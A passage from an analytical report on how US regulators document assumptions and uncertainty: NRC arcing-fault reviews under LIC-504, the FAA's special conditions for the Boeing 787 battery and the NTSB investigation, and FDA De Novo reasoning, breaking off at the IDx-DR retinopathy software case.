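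Staff may also disagree among themselves. The team leader tries to get them to agree on the driving factors and a preferred option. If this fails, the team can do more analysis or ask management to decide based on the existing analysis. Those in the minority can also let the group move on, much as if abstaining in a vote, and the decision authority then hears their view along with the recommendation. Dissenters who want to go further can use the NRC's formal non-concurrence process, set out in a 2014 directive that LIC-504 cites.

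The list of contents for the final record has no separate entry for dissent. A minority view may still appear in the briefing document, which LIC-504 allows but does not require staff to attach to the report.

### Optional forms and a narrow scope

The NRC describes the forms in LIC-504 as guidance. Staff can change them, omit items or not use them at all, as long as the amount of analysis and writing suits the importance of the issue. This flexibility is sensible for small problems, but readers can't tell from a missing entry whether staff considered the matter and found it irrelevant or never thought about it.

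LIC-504 lets staff use qualitative analysis where they cannot calculate a risk. In Revision 5, the NRC put less emphasis on the need for a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of the quality it expects elsewhere. An analyst can say, for example, that a defect slightly reduces the reliability of a pump, as long as the record discusses how uncertain that judgement is. This flexibility makes LIC-504 usable for poorly understood hazards, but a team may call a risk "low" without defining what would count as high.

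LIC-504 applies only to operating plants. Parts of it may be used for research reactors, but new reactor designs are outside its scope, as is any other new technology. The steps and forms could describe almost any decision, so they would carry over to a new technology fairly easily. The thresholds would not, because they depend on an agreed bad outcome, core damage, and on decades of data about the pumps, valves and generators that prevent it.

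For other kinds of decisions, NRC staff have Be riskSMART, the framework in the 2021 guide with the bicycle example. "Be" stands for being clear about the problem, and "SMART" for spotting what can go right or wrong, managing what one can, acting on a decision, realising the result and teaching others what one has learned. The NRC has reported using it to identify options for a problem with low-level radioactive waste that involved both inspection and licensing. Because so little of the framework is about reactors, it is easier than LIC-504 to apply to a new technology but gives staff much less help in judging whether a risk is too high.

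### Electrical arcing faults, 2021–22

A high energy arcing fault is an electrical discharge through the air, powerful enough to blow open a metal cabinet and start a fire. One occurred at the Maanshan plant in Taiwan in 2001. According to Weerakkody, a fault in a circuit breaker damaged six compartments of electrical equipment and cut off outside power. The damage also made one emergency generator unavailable, and the other failed independently, leaving the reactor without alternating current for about two hours.

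Analysts estimate the risk of such faults by drawing a zone of influence around the equipment and assuming the fault destroys everything inside. The NRC had based its zones on a few past events. Between 2014 and 2016, it ran experiments with other countries to check them and found that faults involving aluminium parts might do more damage than expected.

In March 2016 the NRC put the problem into its Generic Issues Program, which handles safety questions common to many plants. The issue stayed there for more than five years, until Furstenau (2021) removed it in *Closure of Proposed Generic Issue PRE-GI-018, "High-Energy Arc Faults Involving Aluminum"*. It no longer met one of the program's seven criteria because staff could not determine the risk without long-term research. Under LIC-504, staff could decide with the information they had.

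Five weeks later, on 5 October 2021, Montecalvo and Moulton (2021), in *Prompt Safety Concern Determination Regarding Aluminum Enhanced High Energy Arcing Faults*, reported that the NRC did not need to act immediately. They gave no estimate of core damage frequency to set against the guide of 1 in 1,000 a year. Their reasons were qualitative:

- Fuses and circuit breakers limit how long a fault lasts, and so how far the damage spreads.
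- Fire barriers around cables protect them from arcing faults as well as ordinary fires.
- More than half of US plants have safety analyses that assume any fire destroys all the unprotected equipment in its area, so a larger zone makes no difference to them.
- At the other plants, the old zones already covered many of the important targets, and some of the new zones were smaller.

These are good reasons, and the argument about fire areas is particularly strong because it holds however large the zone turns out to be. But the memo also says this stage of the analysis "will reaffirm that no immediate safety issue exists", which is the conclusion staff had reached in 2016. A team that expects to reaffirm its earlier answer risks the error LIC-504 calls "confirming evidence", looking for information that supports what one already believes.

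For the longer-term question, staff used a new method that the NRC had developed with the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body. By then the original concern had largely gone, because the data did not support different zones for aluminium and copper. But the research had raised a new concern, because some zones around bus ducts, the metal enclosures that carry heavy currents between equipment, were much larger than in the old method, especially where a fault could last a long time. Unlike the old method, the new one also gave plants credit for fire barriers.

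*High Energy Arcing Faults LIC-504 Team Recommendations* (Rodriguez and Weerakkody, 2022) compares the two methods at two plants whose operators had agreed to help. The table gives the estimated core damage frequency from arcing faults, in accidents per million reactor-years. In these units, the threshold for very low significance is an increase of 1, and the guide for immediate action is a total of 1,000.

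| Plant and equipment | Old method | New method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1, switchgear | 13 | 1.7 | −11 |
| Plant 1, bus ducts | 0.46 | 0.50 | +0.045 |
| Plant 1, total | 14 | 2.2 | −11 |
| Plant 2, switchgear | 0.37 | 0.87 | +0.50 |
| Plant 2, bus ducts | 0.14 | 33 | +33 |
| Plant 2, total | 0.51 | 34 | +34 |

Only the method of calculation had changed at the two plants. At Plant 1 the estimate fell by 0.000011 a year, mainly because of the credit for fire barriers around cables near the switchgear (the cabinets that hold the circuit breakers), but also because faults there are short. At Plant 2 it rose by 0.000034 a year, to more than 60 times its old value, because faults last longer and the larger zones around the bus ducts contain more equipment.

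The increase at Plant 2 is 34 times the threshold for very low significance. It is also more than three times the increase at which the NRC would normally refuse a licence change, and well over half of the staff's 2001 estimate for Davis-Besse. Yet the team found "no significant increase" that would justify a new requirement.

There were several reasons for this advice. The new total at Plant 2 was about a thirtieth of the guide for immediate action, not counting the plant's other risks, which LIC-504 would include. Staff had found no breach of the rules, so they would have had to prove that the rules were inadequate, and they thought the results were highly unlikely to justify that conclusion. Many plants that rely on fire PRAs are already required by their licences to consider operating experience. Weerakkody adds that the fire model for Plant 2 was simplified and covered more severe scenarios,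 so the figure of 34 may well be too high.

The team also made a rough estimate for the whole industry from actual events. Six arcing faults serious enough for the NRC to class them as accident precursors had occurred in about 1,200 reactor-years, or 0.005 a year. For the probability that such an event goes on to damage the core, the team took a high value of 0.001:

0.005 × 0.001 = 0.000005 per year,

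or 5 per million reactor-years. This is small by the NRC's standards, but it is an average. Weerakkody warns that it does not represent any particular plant, and the estimate for Plant 2 is almost seven times as high.

Staff ran sensitivity studies instead of a quantitative uncertainty analysis, changing one or more features of a plant to see how much the estimate moved. Enlarging the zones around Plant 1's bus ducts, as might be appropriate for a plant with longer faults, raised the estimated increase in risk there from 0.045 to 8.9 per million. Removing the credit for protective structures above some of Plant 2's switchgear added 11 per million from that equipment alone. Rodriguez and Weerakkody conclude that risk could increase significantly at plants with long faults. This is hard to reconcile with their overall finding of no significant increase, and they give no numerical threshold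 for what counts as significant.

The team listed 14 options in the NRC's *Summary of the Evaluation of Recommendations*, with reasons for and against each. It used the standard approach's table of options but left out the column for the principles that each option affects. The team recommended eight options, mostly ways of sharing what it had learned with operators and inspectors. It rejected the other six, including doing nothing, ordering plants to make changes and writing a new rule. It decided against doing nothing because arcing faults were still happening and operators could reduce the risk with better maintenance.

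The team gave weaker reasons for rejecting a bulletin, a generic letter and a special round of inspections, the three options that could have produced more information. It argued that the issue was not urgent or significant enough to justify them and that it had learned enough from its two reference plants. But it had chosen those plants partly because their operators were willing to help, and one of the two showed a large increase. Staff decided not to ask how many other plants have long faults and crowded cable rooms, which was the obvious next question.

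The published record is still far better than the one for Davis-Besse. Anyone can see both the increase at Plant 2 and the advice not to act on it, and can check the arithmetic. For example, one total for large early releases of radioactivity is plainly a misprint, ten times too small for the figures above it, and Weerakkody's paper repeats it three months later. The core damage figures in the table are not affected.

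Managers endorsed the recommendations, and the NRC sent operators an information notice with the team's findings. The team hoped the notice would lead operators to improve their maintenance and housekeeping, but any such changes are voluntary, and the team recommended no specific check on whether operators make them. The NRC then published the final version of the new method, *High Energy Arcing Fault Frequency and Consequence Modeling*, in April 2023.

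## Special conditions for the Boeing 787 battery

NRC staff use LIC-504 mostly when a hazard appears in a plant that is already running. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can often act earlier, because it must approve a new type of aircraft before the aircraft can carry passengers. The manufacturer also bears the burden of proof, which under LIC-504 falls on the regulator. In September 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it planned to use lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner. The FAA had no suitable rules for these batteries, so it wrote new ones.

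### How the FAA handles a novel feature

The FAA prescribes special conditions when its rules lack adequate or appropriate safety standards for an aircraft because of a "novel or unusual design feature" (14 CFR § 21.16, 2014). These are extra requirements for that one type of aircraft. They should make it as safe as the existing rules intended, and the FAA may not use them to raise its standards for ordinary features.

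Staff first describe the problem in an issue paper, which they use to track a significant question until the FAA and the applicant resolve it. According to the FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), staff used to handle such questions in conversations and letters, and many unresolved ones were discovered only late in a project.

For a novel feature, the issue paper sets out the basis for a special condition, why it is needed and its proposed wording. The local certification office sends the paper with a full justification to the directorate in charge, and the proposed wording becomes the starting point for a public notice. Staff write a special condition even if the applicant has promised to comply anyway, because they want an exact record of the requirements that applied.

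The most common kind of issue paper covers the method of compliance, which is the tests or analyses an applicant will use to show that it meets a requirement. For the 787 battery, the requirements were mostly sound, and the problems were in the method of compliance.

### The nine conditions of 2007

The FAA set out its concerns about the 787 battery in a March 2006 issue paper. Airlines had little experience with lithium-ion batteries, but makers of mobile phones and electric cars had already had safety problems with them. The main danger is thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature and pressure inside a cell. Lithium-ion batteries are more prone to it than the older nickel-cadmium and lead-acid types, especially when they are overcharged. Some also contain a flammable liquid that can feed a fire if it leaks.

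The FAA had been through something similar before. As more small aircraft carried nickel-cadmium batteries, battery fires became more common, and the agency added rules in 1977 and 1978. This time it wrote the requirements before the aircraft flew. In the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007), nine conditions replace four paragraphs of the general battery rule:

1. Cell temperatures and pressures stay safe during any foreseeable charging or discharging, and during any failure of the charger or monitor that Boeing has not shown to be extremely remote.
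2. The design rules out self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure.
3. Explosive or toxic gases do not build up to hazardous quantities in the aircraft.
4. The installation meets the fire protection rules for flammable fluids.
5. Escaping corrosive fluids or gases do not cause a major failure in nearby structure or equipment.
6. The most heat that a short circuit in the battery or a single cell can produce does not endanger the structure or essential systems.
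7. The charging system automatically prevents overheating and overcharging, and disconnects the battery if it overheats or fails.
8. The crew gets a warning when a battery needed for safe flight holds too little charge.
9. Maintenance instructions cover capacity checks and the storage of spare batteries.

The second condition is broad enough to cover what later went wrong. Broad wording makes sense for a technology with few past failures, because it can cover causes nobody has thought of yet. But the condition sets no numerical requirement and prescribes no test, so its effect depended on how Boeing would show compliance.

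The FAA received comments only from the Air Line Pilots Association. The union stressed that preventing a battery fire was critical, and attached a 2006 research report by the FAA itself. The report had found that even a small fire could heat a lithium-ion cell until it sprayed out flammable liquid. The FAA replied that it shared the concern and that the requirements "are intended to prevent lithium battery fires". It issued the conditions as proposed. Its reply stated the purpose of the rules but did not address the evidence about how cells behave when heated. The FAA could have asked whether one overheating cell might heat a neighbouring cell enough to have the same effect.

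### The assumption that a failure would stay in one cell

In *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what happened next. Each 787 carries two eight-cell batteries of the same model. One is the main battery, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit (APU) in the tail. Boeing hired the French company Thales to design the power conversion system, and Thales hired the Japanese company GS Yuasa to develop and make the batteries.

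In a safety assessment dated September 2009, Boeing classed battery venting with smoke and fire as catastrophic, and venting without fire as hazardous. Catastrophic events must have a probability below 1 in a billion per flight hour, and hazardous ones below 1 in 10 million. Boeing identified overcharging as the only known way for a battery to vent with fire, so it added protections to make overcharging extremely improbable. It classed internal short circuits, in which current leaks between the layers inside a cell, as hazardous.

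That classification depended on assuming that a short-circuited cell would vent without setting off its neighbours. If the failure could spread and start a fire, internal short circuits would belong in the catastrophic class, where the limit is 100 times stricter. The assumption was therefore a key one as LIC-504 defines the term, because a reasonable alternative would have changed the result.

Boeing had some evidence that a short circuit in one cell would not cause the others to vent. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery to short-circuit it. The cell gave off smoke, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent. However, GS Yuasa used a preproduction battery with a different arrangement of vents, and did not ground the metal case as it would be on the aircraft. It also ran the test at the normal temperature of the equipment bay,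 far below the battery's maximum of 158 degrees Fahrenheit. The companies told investigators that they had done other nail tests on whole batteries, but no documentation of those tests was available.

After the 2013 failures, the NTSB worked with the safety testing company UL to repeat the nail test, and so did the Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB):

| Test | Case grounded? | Temperature | Did the failure spread? |
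|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | About 50–59°F | No |
| NTSB and UL | No | 158°F | Yes, to all cells |
| JTSB, first setup | No | 86°F | No |
| JTSB, second setup | Yes | 86°F | Yes |
| JTSB, third setup | Yes | 158°F | Yes |

The failure spread at high temperature even without grounding, and at 86 degrees when the case was grounded. The JTSB also connected its grounded batteries to the charger, so its tests cannot separate the effect of grounding from that of the charger. Still, GS Yuasa had tested a cool, ungrounded battery, which was probably the most favourable combination.

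Other evidence from the development programme was mixed. In the same month as the nail test, a development battery caught fire while charging at Securaplane, another supplier. The suspected cause was an internal short circuit, followed by overcharging of at least one other cell. In July 2009 a single cell vented during an electrical system test, but its neighbours did not. The NTSB did not accept this as confirmation of the nail test, because the 2009 test was not designed to study how failures spread. GS Yuasa's formal abuse tests never drove a cell into thermal runaway.

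### How the assumption passed review

Boeing said it had followed a draft FAA advisory circular on safety assessments. A committee had finished the draft in 2002, but the FAA had still not issued it in 2014. The draft advises applicants to identify and justify their assumptions, and to build extra caution into the analysis or the design where they cannot fully do so. Boeing neither stated nor justified the assumption about neighbouring cells in its assessment.

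Boeing engineers authorised to act on the FAA's behalf reviewed the assessment several times, as did FAA engineers, but none of them noticed the gap. The NTSB thinks one reason was that no document connected each special condition with the related hazards, the assumptions about them, Boeing's design requirements and the test results. Boeing's battery specification had no requirement for what should happen when one cell was in thermal runaway, so reviewers were less likely to notice that a test was missing. The available minutes of monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA contain no discussion of the assumption.

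Read literally, the second special condition rules out thermal runaway even in a single cell. Boeing accepted that one cell could go into thermal runaway but argued that it would not spread to others. Comparing the condition with Boeing's argument would have raised the question of whether the argument satisfied it. Boeing's interpretation may have been reasonable, but somebody should have had to defend it in writing.

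Unlike the NRC staff at Davis-Besse, who had not thought of a corroded lid, Boeing's engineers had considered whether a failure could spread and had a test result. They could easily have written down their assumption that it would not spread, and a reviewer could then have asked why they had relied on one test of a cool, ungrounded battery. The NTSB thinks that if Boeing had been more cautious, reviewers would probably have required more thorough testing or a design that could withstand the failure of every cell.

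### Two failures in 52,000 flight hours

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. The aircraft had been delivered less than three weeks earlier and had flown for 169 hours. A mechanic found flames at the auxiliary power unit battery, where a short circuit in one cell had spread to the other seven. The passengers had already left, and one firefighter was slightly hurt. Nine days later, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight over Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded the US 787 fleet the same day.

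Boeing had estimated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. By the time of these two failures the whole 787 fleet had flown for less than 52,000 hours. At Boeing's rate, the expected number of failures in that time was

52,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.0052,

or roughly one chance in 190 of seeing even one. The observed rate was

2 ÷ 52,000 = 0.000038 per flight hour,

or once in 26,000 hours. This is about 385 times the estimate. If failures were independent and Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two or more in so few hours would have been about 1 in 74,000.

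Statistical uncertainty alone cannot explain the gap between the observed rate and Boeing's estimate. The observed rate is based on only two events, and stopping the count just after the second biases it somewhat upward. But even the low end of the usual 95 percent range for the true rate is about 47 times Boeing's estimate. If Boeing meant its estimate per battery, the observed rate would be halved, because each aircraft has two batteries, but it would still be about 190 times the estimate.

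Boeing based its estimate on data from the battery maker, GS Yuasa, which had about 14,000 large cells of a similar design in industrial use. None had ever vented. If all those cells had run continuously for one year, they would have run for a total of about 123 million hours. With no failures in that time, one could be 95 percent confident that a cell fails less than once in 41 million hours, or about once in 5 million hours for an eight-cell battery. For the industrial cells, an estimate of 1 in 10 million may have been reasonable.

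The mistake was to apply GS Yuasa's method to an aircraft without checking that the stresses were similar to those in the earlier use. The NTSB accepted that the method was normal for parts under similar stress, but found no documented comparison of the stresses. An aircraft battery goes through repeated changes in altitude and has to deliver a very large current to start the APU. When investigators simulated such starts, they found intense heating at a riveted joint inside a cell. The battery's monitor, which measured temperature at only two of the metal bars that connect the cells, did not detect this heating.

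GS Yuasa also acknowledged that the industrial cells had a somewhat different chemistry, which it argued could change the effect of a failure but not its probability. By that reasoning, the industrial data were not evidence that a failure in a 787 battery would stay in one cell, but Boeing cited them, together with the nail test, to support that conclusion.

Boeing also carried over the battery's maximum operating temperature, 158 degrees, from the nickel-cadmium batteries on its other aircraft. In tests after the fire, the 787 cells began to heat themselves at 144 degrees.

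Boeing's assessment gave an estimated rate of 1 in 10 million, the same as the limit, which left no margin if aircraft proved harder on batteries than industrial use. More failure-free hours from the industrial cells would have made the estimate more precise, but would not have shown whether it applied to aircraft. To let readers judge the figure, Boeing needed to state beside it that the data came from another product and explain why it considered the two comparable.

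### What the NTSB recommended and how Boeing and the FAA replied

The NTSB concluded that the fire occurred because Boeing had not designed against the worst effects of an internal short circuit and the FAA had not identified this weakness during certification. Nobody established what caused the short circuit, and the French accident investigation bureau asked the NTSB to include this among its findings. Investigators had seen wrinkles in the cell windings and possible sources of metal debris at GS Yuasa's factory, either of which could lead to a short circuit. The FAA had not audited the factory before the fire because it regarded the battery as a redundant system.

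The NTSB made several recommendations about assumptions:

- The FAA should train its engineers to check that applicants identify and justify their assumptions and data sources, and that they add a suitable degree of caution for new technology.
- It should write guidance on tracing each special condition to the evidence that the design meets it.
- It should require applicants to discuss key assumptions, and how they validated them, at certification planning meetings.
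- Boeing should change its own process so that it validates the conclusions of safety assessments for new technology.

Earlier in 2014 the NTSB had also called for a test that forces one cell into thermal runaway under worst-case conditions, with the battery installed as it is on the aircraft. The NTSB wanted the FAA to consult independent experts early in the certification of new technology.

At a hearing in April 2013, Boeing's representative defended the original testing, saying that it had been state of the art and that no failure had spread in any of the tests. This was true of the tests he listed, but most of them could not have shown a failure spreading. Boeing's redesign added insulation between the cells and put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft. The enclosure should protect the aircraft even if all eight cells fail, so safety no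 longer depends on the assumption that a failure will not spread between cells, or on the estimated failure rate. The special conditions had not required this much protection.

The FAA approved the redesign in April 2013, after its specialists had watched the tests. In March 2014, a joint team from the FAA and Boeing reported that the 787 "was soundly designed" and "met its intended safety level". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the record of the original battery, whose cells vented hundreds of times as often as predicted. The team also praised the two organisations' processes for correcting problems before and after certification. The grounding and redesign are evidence that they could correct a problem after certification, but the NTSB mainly criticised what they had missed before it.

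In August 2014 the FAA replied to the NTSB's earlier recommendations, saying that it was helping an industry committee revise the standard for lithium batteries and consider the need for a single-cell runaway test. Until the revision was ready, it would use issue papers to tell applicants which tests it would accept. It was also reviewing batteries it had already approved, and planned internal meetings about the expert panel. The NTSB considered this acceptable but kept the recommendations open. It worried that a standard for the battery alone might miss the effects of installing it in an aircraft. The Japanese tests support this concern, since grounding the case and connecting the charger may have determined whether the failure spread.

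### FAA practice since then

The FAA's requirements now address the spread of battery failures. In March 2026 it issued special conditions for lithium batteries in the emergency lighting of some Textron business jets. PolicyRisk, a service that summarises regulations, lists nine requirements. They are much like those for the 787, but one is to prevent a failure from propagating, so an applicant can no longer leave it as an unstated assumption that failures will not spread.

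After two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Congress changed the wider certification process through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2026) summarises two of the duties in section 105(a). Applicants for new or amended approvals of large airliners must disclose safety critical information to the FAA. The agency must also set several milestones during certification at which it assesses whether changes to a system have made it novel or unusual.

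The milestones help when a manufacturer gradually turns a familiar system into something new, but they would have made little difference to the 787 battery because the FAA treated it as novel from early on. The disclosure duty is more relevant, but it depends on the applicant recognising that it has made an assumption it should disclose.

The FAA has carried out parts of section 105(a) through interim policy. It issued the first notice in November 2023, almost three years after the act, and extended the policy again in March 2026. According to the latest notice, as published by the manufacturers' association GAMA, the previous version took account of an August 2024 rule that standardised the criteria for safety assessments of aircraft systems. The FAA's *Order 8100.20* points to existing agency processes, mainly certification plans and issue papers, for resolving technical issues at set stages.

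The FAA also wants to write fewer special conditions. In June 2026 it proposed turning frequently issued ones into general rules, as reported in AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*. The U.S. Department of Transportation has since announced that the comment period will be extended. The FAA has already replaced special conditions with general rules in some areas. For example, the FAA's *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026) allows applicants to comply with a new general rule on how automatic flight controls interact with an aircraft's structure, which once required special conditions. This approach seems sensible for features that engineers now understand well, and it should leave staff more time for unfamiliar ones.

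*Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill that would require a plan to improve the issue paper process. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014) is still in force. The bill is mainly meant to speed up the approval of new kinds of aircraft, such as electric air taxis, which has taken years. It would give the FAA 270 days to add standard expected timelines for major steps, including issue papers (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Timelines could stop disputes from dragging on. But when a technology is new, staff may need to ask for a test to be repeated under harsher conditions, and a deadline would make it harder for them to insist.

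## Written reasons for new medical devices at the FDA

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a new kind of medical device onto the market, it often sets requirements for every later device of that kind as well, whereas the FAA wrote its 2007 battery conditions for a single type of aircraft. The FDA's reasons for one decision can therefore affect devices that nobody has designed yet.

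### The De Novo route

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by the harm they could do, as the FDA explains in *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019). Class I devices need only general controls, the basic rules for all devices. Class II devices also need special controls, which are requirements for one type of device, such as particular tests or warnings. Class III includes devices that sustain life or may pose an unreasonable risk, when the FDA does not know enough to rely on these controls alone. Makers of Class III devices must apply for premarket approval, which typically requires clinical evidence.

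Makers of many moderate-risk devices can use the 510(k), an easier route than premarket approval. They must show, often without testing the device on patients, that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. A new kind of device has no predicate, so its maker would otherwise have to seek premarket approval, even for a fairly harmless product. The De Novo route lets the maker instead ask the FDA to put the device in Class I or II. The FDA agrees if controls can give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

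In *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), the FDA expects staff to understand a De Novo device well enough to explain all its risks and benefits. This is a high standard for a new device, and staff can apply it only to risks they know about. The FDA has good reason to be careful, because later manufacturers can use the device as the predicate for their own devices.

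### Section 517A and who can ask for the reasons

In July 2012 Congress added section 517A to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section requires the FDA's device centre to provide a "substantive summary of the scientific and regulatory rationale" for its significant decisions, including major disagreements and how it resolved them. This is stricter than LIC-504, under which NRC staff may leave a minority view out of the final record. But the FDA, like other US agencies, already had a general duty to give reasons, so section 517A mainly added requirements for the form of the summary and the recording of disagreements.

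The agency lists what a summary should contain in the FDA's *Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) Appeals Processes* (2020):

- the rationale for the decision
- how the FDA applied the "least burdensome" rules, under which it asks only for the information it needs
- disagreements whose resolution had a direct bearing on the decision
- the published research and technical standards on which the decision maker relied

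The lead reviewer's final memo can serve as the summary. The FDA's list of what a summary should contain does not include assumptions, missing data or uncertainty. A summary could therefore meet the FDA's standard without showing how sure the reviewers were.

In its 2020 guidance, the FDA applied section 517A to 510(k) decisions, premarket approvals and permissions for clinical trials, among others. It excluded final De Novo decisions, warning letters and requests for more information. The FDA therefore had no duty under that section to give written reasons for its final De Novo decisions, which cover devices with no precedent, where written reasons are most useful.

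Congress amended the list in December 2022 to include decisions on "a petition for classification" under the part of the Act that contains the De Novo route. This probably covers De Novo decisions, although the FDA calls De Novo applications requests, not petitions. The agency has kept its 2020 guidance, with a note that parts may be out of date. It still cited the guidance in a November 2025 notice, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Fine-Tunes Appeals for Device Decision Disputes* (2025).

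Only someone who has submitted or is seeking to submit an application may request the summary, and the FDA limits requests to the applicant's own device. Congress did not update this clause in 2022, so it still refers only to a "report or application". This makes a De Novo applicant's right to the summary less clear than the FDA's duty to write one.

Everyone else has to file a freedom of information request. The FDA would then remove trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but it does not claim the exemption that protects agencies' internal deliberations. Anyone may ask a more senior official to review a significant decision, but only within 30 days, so a patients' group could easily have to challenge a decision before seeing the reasons for it.

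### The benefit-risk worksheet

For De Novo requests and premarket approvals, FDA reviewers fill in a worksheet of up to nine questions. The current version dates from August 2019.

| Question | What the reviewer enters |
|---|---|
| 1. Is there any evidence of clinical benefit? | Kinds of evidence; yes or no |
| 2. How uncertain are the benefits? | Sources of uncertainty; low, medium or high |
| 3. Are the known or probable risks more than minimal? | Kinds of risk; yes or no |
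| 4. How uncertain are the risks? | Sources of uncertainty; low, medium or high |
| 5. Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Yes, or unable to conclude |
| 6. Do they, given other considerations? | For example, patients' views or a lack of alternatives |
| 7. Do they, if someone reduces the risks? | For example, warnings or training |
| 8. Do they, with action after the device is on sale? | For example, a further study |
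| 9. Is there evidence of benefit for a modified use? | Yes (start again) or no (refuse) |

From question 5 onwards, the reviewer stops at the first "yes" and explains it. This order somewhat favours approval, since a device has four chances to pass before the reviewer considers changing its intended use. However, a reviewer who cannot reach a conclusion must write down what information would support one. This is useful for a new technology because it turns a doubt into a request for specific evidence.

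For questions 2 and 4, reviewers tick boxes for sources of uncertainty, such as a wide statistical range, missing data or trial users who differ from everyday users. Common weaknesses are harder to overlook with these boxes than with the blank confidence column in LIC-504. But the worksheet does not define low, medium or high uncertainty, so two reviewers could tick the same boxes and reach different ratings.

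The FDA's definition of risk is a bigger problem for new devices. Valid scientific evidence must support a "probable" risk, and the FDA generally does not count theoretical risks. This stops speculation from blocking useful products, but it also means that a plausible but untested type of failure may have no place in the weighing, except under "other". At Boeing, the spread of a battery failure from cell to cell was a risk of this kind until 2013.

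The FDA illustrates the worksheet with a hypothetical implant for patients who have tried every other treatment. About 75 percent of patients benefit substantially, 1 percent die from the surgery, and fewer than 3 percent suffer harm from the device itself. The trial lasted a year, and the maker supplied no information about removing the implant. The reviewer rates the uncertainty of both benefits and risks as medium and cannot reach a conclusion at question 5. At question 6 the reviewer notes that patients accept the uncertainty and have no alternative, but still cannot conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks. At question 7 the reviewer considers measures such as limiting the operation to specially trained surgeons, and the FDA says it would probably approve the device.

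### How much uncertainty the FDA accepts

The FDA sets no numerical limit on uncertainty. It points out that the law requires "reasonable", not absolute, assurance of safety and effectiveness. How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on the likely benefits and risks, the other treatments that exist and the quality of the evidence for them, patients' views, and whether more trials before approval are feasible. For a De Novo device, the FDA may accept more uncertainty if the risks are minimal or special controls can reduce them.

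Two FDA decisions show how the factors combine. The agency approved a device for a rare and rapidly fatal cancer because its side effects were milder than those of standard treatment, although the evidence that it worked as well was uncertain. It refused to approve a permanent birth control implant that had prevented pregnancy over two years. A few implants had broken, which no laboratory or animal test had predicted, and women had safe alternatives.

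The FDA may tolerate more uncertainty in an innovative device than in an established one, partly because later versions may be better. The NTSB gave nearly the opposite advice after the 787 battery fires, calling for extra caution with new technology. Both positions can be right, because delay harms a patient who has no other treatment, whereas airlines already had a working battery. A record that relies on the FDA's argument should therefore explain what patients would lose by waiting.

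The FDA can also let a maker collect some of the evidence after approval. But it admits that such studies have struggled to recruit patients, since they can get the device without joining one. A promise of later data is weak support for a decision unless there is good reason to expect the data, such as an existing patient registry.

### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. IDx-DR is software that checks for it in photographs, two of each eye, which a clinic sends to a server. It recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or testing again in 12 months. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, it was the first device authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

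The FDA received the De Novo request for IDx-DR on 12 January 2018 and granted it 89 days later, on 11 April. The device had a Breakthrough designation, which speeds up review (Jones Day, *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device*, 2018). The agency published its reasons in a 13-page *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* (reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*).

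IDx, the maker, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. None had symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. For part of the trial, IDx sought out people with high blood sugar to find more cases of serious disease. The staff who took the photographs had no experience photographing eyes and received four hours of training. A professional photographer then took more detailed images with a different camera, and three expert readers graded them by majority vote without seeing the software's results.

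The trial counted people as having the disease if they had anything worse than mild retinopathy, including swelling at the centre of the retina. It measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software detected, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software cleared. IDx could compare the software's results with the readers' for 819 people, of whom 198 had the disease and 621 did not.

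| Measure | Target | Result | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 81.9–92.9% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 89.5% (556 of 621) | 86.9–93.1% |

The software met both targets, but by a much smaller margin for sensitivity than for specificity. If it had missed five more people, it would have detected 168 of 198, or 84.8 percent, and failed the sensitivity target. The lower end of the estimated range for sensitivity is below the target, so the true sensitivity could be too.

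IDx set the targets before the trial, a step GAO found missing at Davis-Besse. The FDA explained only that the targets reflected expected enrolment and regulatory requirements. It gave no medical reason for allowing a test to miss 15 percent of cases.

The FDA did report a calculation that weakens the result. Of the people left out of the comparison, 35 had no completed grading from the readers. If all 35 had the disease, sensitivity would fall to 80.7 percent, well below the target. That figure must still count some of the 35 as detected, because if the software had missed them all, sensitivity would be

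173 ÷ (198 + 35) = 74 percent.

Neither case is likely, because only about a quarter of the other participants, including those whose photographs the software rejected, had the disease. But the FDA deserves credit for publishing a figure below its own target, because readers can use it to judge how much the missing data matter.

The summary is inconsistent about missing results. In one passage, the FDA counts 40 people without a usable grading from the readers and 33 without a result from the software. In another, it gives 35 and 38. Both pairs add up to 73, and the difference hardly affects the conclusion, but the FDA should have reconciled them.

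### The limits and reasons the FDA recorded

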